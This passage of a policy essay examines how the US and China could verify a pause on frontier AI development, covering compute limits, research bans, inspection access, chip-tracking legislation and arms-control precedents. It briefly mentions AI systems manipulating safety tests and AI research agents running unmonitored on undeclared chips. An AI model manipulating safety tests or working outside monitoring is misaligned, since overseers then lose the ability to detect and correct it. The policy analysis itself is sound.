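Research on algorithms is far harder to check than large training runs. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which researchers had developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls a cluster that small effectively undetectable, and it would also fall below MIRI's 16-chip threshold. At the speed in the example, eight chips could complete 10²¹ operations, roughly the total compute behind such an innovation, in under four days.

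Many ideas that work in experiments on a few chips fail in large models, so advancing the frontier eventually requires larger tests, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Researchers could still collect promising ideas for years and try them all at once when the pause ended.

Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, most of them aimed at people and organisations. Inspectors could interview researchers, station auditors in companies, use AI to review code for forbidden work, or have undercover agents offer jobs on fake secret projects. The number of people who can advance the frontier is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so monitoring them is at least possible. Scher guesses that a ban with serious penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.26-fold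 or less, and a compute limit would stay effective for many years. Both the cut in effort and the proportional slowdown are guesses, but they show how a research ban could help a great deal even if inspectors missed some violations.

AI is already making it less effective to rely on insiders to reveal violations, because a project that leaves most of its research to AI agents has few employees who can quit, gossip or take a reward for reporting it. Inspectors could monitor AI agents on declared chips much more thoroughly than they could monitor human researchers, and with fewer legal objections, but they could not monitor agents running on a few undeclared chips.

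### Which rules governments could check

The more ordinary work a rule allows, the harder it is to check:

| Rule | Could inspectors check it? | Most likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres above about 10 megawatts | Largely now, with satellites and site visits | Build underground or inside a factory |
| Declared chips stay switched off | Now, with inspectors and cameras on site | Leave chips off the list |
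| New chips go only to monitored sites | Soon for Nvidia's; for Huawei's, only with access to Chinese factories | Understate production |
| Declared chips serve approved models and do no training | Crudely within a year or two; reliably only after more engineering and hostile testing | Disguise training as customer service |
| A fixed share of compute goes to development | Only after years of engineering | Label development as safety research |
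| No training above 10²⁷ operations anywhere | Partly now, less each year as methods improve | Use a smaller secret site for longer |
| No research on better algorithms | Hardly at all for small experiments | Work on a few chips with AI agents |

The timings in the middle rows are rough because they depend mostly on funding and on whether anyone finds a serious flaw in the designs. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter said in July that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing, Fortune reported, and the world still lacked them in December.

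If Washington and Beijing wanted a pause in early 2027, they could check only a crude version. Each could declare its large data centres, admit inspectors, and switch off or disconnect the chips it would otherwise use for training. The remaining chips could keep serving customers, but only in small groups with slow links between them. This would waste a lot of expensive hardware. As taps and recomputation became reliable, the two governments could let more of the chips run again.

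## What assurance each state would demand

A reliable inspection method works only if governments let the inspectors in, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often have a good reason to refuse. Inspectors have to see enough to notice cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war or an arms race. If any access sufficient to detect cheating would also reveal too much, the two states can't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

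In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible only if the inspected state can be open enough that it wouldn't cheat, but not so open that the inspecting state would gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it had learned. With too little openness, the inspected state would cheat because it would probably get away with it.

In the earlier example, a pause was worth 60 to each state, and a state that trusted its rival would comply if it faced at least a 50% chance of detection. The figures below are invented, but they show how a maximum changes the picture:

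| Access | Chance of detecting a cheat in time | Value to the inspecting state of quitting and using what it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 40 | Fails, because cheating pays |
| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 55% | 50 | Holds |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 90% | 75 | Fails, because exploiting the secrets pays |

If suspicion raised the required chance of detection to 69%, as it did in that example, none of the three would work.

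Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections gave away no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything. Their result assumes the other state could respond to cheating as quickly under the deal as without one. That is doubtful for a pause, since a country that had stopped training would need time to restart.

### Secrets inside a data centre

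Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so an inspector with direct access could steal a company's most valuable product. Weights are probably the easiest secret to protect, though, because inspectors can compare hashes without seeing the model. China also has less to lose if weights leak, since its companies already publish the weights of many of their best models.

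Training methods are harder to protect because an inspector can remember a good idea. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that even records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power readings, those records might reveal a company's development schedule. A government could also store them and analyse them again later with better AI.

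Military computing is the hardest case. As Daley notes, a single cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and weapons programmes, and inspectors there could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips in a crisis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. That would make new commercial sites easier to inspect, but the armed forces would still have their own chips. An agreement that exempted those chips would leave an obvious place to train a forbidden model.

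A government may also want to hide a weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Beijing might not want Washington to learn how many of Huawei's chips fail, and an American company might not want anyone to see how badly it guards its models.

A refusal to allow inspections is weak evidence of cheating. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

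### What each government would ask for

Neither government has offered a pause, so neither has published its conditions for one. Xiao (2026) noted in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that Beijing had not even set out a clear public agenda for the AI talks. Any account of the likely demands has to rely on official complaints about other matters, semi-official hints and analysts.

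| Demand | Basis | What the other side would fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington:** account for hidden and smuggled chips | Official as an aim of export controls, inferred as a term of a pause | A full map of China's computing capacity |
| Cover state and military projects | Inferred | Exposure of military secrets |
| Count computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | Official as an aim of export controls, inferred as a term of a pause | American oversight of Chinese business in other countries |
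| Limit the free release of powerful models | Partly official | Loss of China's main route to foreign users |
| **Beijing:** hold American companies to the same disclosure and audit rules | Semi-official | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Cover American models kept inside companies | Inferred | Theft of the most advanced models |
| Chips that nobody can control remotely | Official | Smuggled chips that nobody can trace |
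| Relief from export controls | Official as a complaint, inferred as a condition | Faster Chinese progress |
| A promise that survives American elections | Inferred | A limit that a later president can't adjust |

Washington would probably first ask China to account for the chips there that have no known owner, since a promise not to train on declared chips would mean little if many of these remained undeclared. A Chinese company could also train in a third country that had not signed the agreement.

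The demand about free releases has some official support. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent's reported agenda before the September talks included keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. But Washington is divided. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models and met strong resistance from American technology companies, many of which use them. Beijing might agree to hold back future releases above some level.

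Beijing's best-documented demand is that Washington first prove that any rules bind its own companies. It came from Yuyuantantian, an account run by the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking. The account's August 30 post specified safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), and called for all parties to decide jointly what counted as a security threat. It also accused Washington of trying to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. The talks went ahead three weeks later without any such proof being made public, so the demand was probably an opening position.

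The post contained no explicit request for access to unreleased models, but Beijing would have good reason to make one. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were already worried that someone might use Anthropic's Mythos against their country, and that they questioned why Anthropic denied China access to it. A pause that covered only released models would let American companies keep working on the systems that worry Beijing most. But letting China inspect those systems would give a rival state access to the models that American companies guard most closely.

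Xiao made the smaller request that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Beijing tolerated new chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting but might be less patient before signing a pause.

### The Nvidia dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export controls. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

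The lawmakers did have such plans. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two weeks before the summons, listed several ways to check that an exported chip was where it should be. They included on-site audits, certificates from an American company that still controlled the chips, and location signals.

Support for the chip security bill grew in March 2026, after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A House panel approved the bill a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, a leading supporter praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power".

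The US semiconductor industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to verify an AI agreement, but a Chinese official who already suspected that Nvidia could track its chips would take it as confirmation.

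In July, Beijing denounced the act and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, making it harder for the president to offer those chips in a deal.

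A chip that reports its location can't necessarily be switched off from abroad. But the report would depend on software or firmware that an American company wrote, and Beijing would have to trust that the code did nothing else. China would also learn nothing about chips in the United States, because the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies the checks to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries.

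Rehman, a blogger who favours stricter checks, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to move the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. If the system worked, it would give engineers useful experience tracking large numbers of chips. But Beijing would have first encountered the technology as a way to enforce sanctions on China, and might well refuse to accept it later in a treaty.

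China and the United States would each suspect a monitoring device made by the other, as they already suspect each other's technology. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned the model from internal use. American officials have restricted Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds.

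### Lessons from earlier treaties

In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. Coe and Vaynman write that a narrower American plan rescued the negotiations. It limited intrusive inspections to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military's secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence.

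The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Their inspectors succeeded partly because they had a narrow question to answer. An AI equivalent would be a device that reported only whether a cluster was training a model above the limit. That is harder to build, because a training run has no feature as hard to disguise as a missile's dimensions.

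The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then cheated for two decades, expanding its weapons programme largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. The programme continued even after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

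Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. In Daley's summary, cooperation is easier when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and harder when it is mixed in with legitimate industry. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large AI data centre is easier to find than a fermenter, but the same chips may run both permitted and forbidden work.

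Companies can also block inspections. In the 1990s American drug firms lobbied against adding verification to the biological weapons treaty because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI companies have at least as much to protect. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outside evaluators employee-level access, but have not offered it to Chinese officials.

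China's record on arms-control verification is mixed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has received hundreds of routine inspections. It also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and hosts monitoring stations for it. But during the test-ban negotiations, Chinese diplomats resisted letting one country's intelligence trigger an inspection of another, and the final text requires 30 votes on a 51-member council to approve an inspection. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it isn't in force, so no country can yet demand such an inspection. China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons, and it suspended arms-control talks with Washington in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

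On this record, Beijing would accept routine visits to declared civilian data centres much more readily than a surprise inspection based on an American tip. But routine visits are a poor way to find secret sites. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let each country run its own verification effort. It also adopts a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other remote sensing.

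American withdrawals give Beijing a different reason to worry. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment sites that inspectors had visited for years. The United States already knew where those sites were, so the inspections may have added little to what it knew, but a Chinese general asked to open a data centre to inspectors would probably remember the bombing.

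The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, before Russia tested that missile. A fixed end date for AI inspections would therefore be risky if the limits were meant to continue. Unlike the Iran deal, the INF Treaty had Senate approval, but the president could still withdraw with six months' notice.

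A promise that is certain to survive American elections may therefore be impossible. Asia Society adds that even a promise with political support can falter when the officials responsible for it change every four years. Beijing could instead ask for terms that would limit its losses if Washington withdrew, such as a long notice period and the right to keep its training clusters ready for use. But clusters that could restart quickly would also help China cheat quickly, so Washington would want to monitor China more closely if it had such protections.

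### Proposals that don't depend on trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman, a former Israeli official who led efforts against money laundering, suggests agreeing on when to slow AI development rather than on how fast it should go. The two governments would choose early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in compute. If those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, they would slow or stop development steps agreed in advance. Cheating would have to be detectable and have serious enough consequences that both sides did better by complying.

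This approach avoids a dispute over a permanent limit on the pace of development, and neither government would have to give up anything until a warning sign appeared. But most of the signs would appear first inside companies. A government that expected a high reading to stop its developers would have a reason to delay or adjust the report, so inspectors would still need access to the measurements. The United States, as the leading country, would also probably reach the thresholds first. If only it had to stop, it would lose its lead, and if both countries had to, China would stop while it was still behind.

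**Neutral inspectors** could in principle remove the conflict between openness and secrecy by seeing everything and reporting only whether each country was complying. Coe and Vaynman doubt that this would work unless both states trusted the inspectors to report cheating and to keep out spies, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers it more likely that an international AI agency would consist of American allies without China. Beijing would be unlikely to see such an agency as neutral. Many of the people who understand frontier training well enough to inspect it work for American or Chinese companies.

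**Jointly built hardware** would make each side less dependent on the other's honesty. Engineers from both countries could design a monitoring device together from simple parts and build many copies. Each side would then take apart some copies chosen at random and let inspectors install the rest. A government that hid a backdoor in a few devices would risk its rival finding one, and if it hid one in every device, the rival would almost certainly find it, provided the rival knew what to look for. The devices would not need advanced chips, so building them together would reveal few valuable designs.

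Daley wants such devices to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can check what they collect, keep and disclose. He cites work that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Intelligence agencies could still combine the permitted data with what they have learned elsewhere.

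States can also avoid the problem by limiting only what they can observe from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s covered large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, and left out aircraft and armies. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could have extended control to mechanised forces by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. Shutting down every large AI training cluster would be a similar approach, since verifying it would require less access to secrets than verifying a rule that allowed only some training.

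Daley considers a less demanding deal in which each country declares training runs above a certain size without promising to limit them. Breaking it would do less harm than breaking a pause, so imperfect checks might be enough. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from reaching some capability first would not want to announce its run. An Uppsala University comparison of past treaties (2026) also favours lighter measures. It found that oversight increases only partly with the danger of a weapon, and concluded that additional monitoring requirements would be easier to obtain for AI than more intrusive inspections. Such measures may suit a first agreement, but a pause would give each side a strong reason to ask for stronger checks.

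No verification design can settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about risk, not seismologists' findings. Critics who oppose a deal anyway can keep asking for more proof. Some already oppose one, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

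Joint tests could at least narrow the technical part of that argument. Before the comprehensive test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades trying out ways to detect nuclear explosions. Daley wants American and Chinese engineers to do similar work on AI monitoring devices in much shorter cycles, measuring what each device can detect, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Neither government has publicly proposed testing these devices. The August post that set out Beijing's terms mentioned joint testing of dangerous AI capabilities, and Bessent has proposed exchanging methods for testing models.
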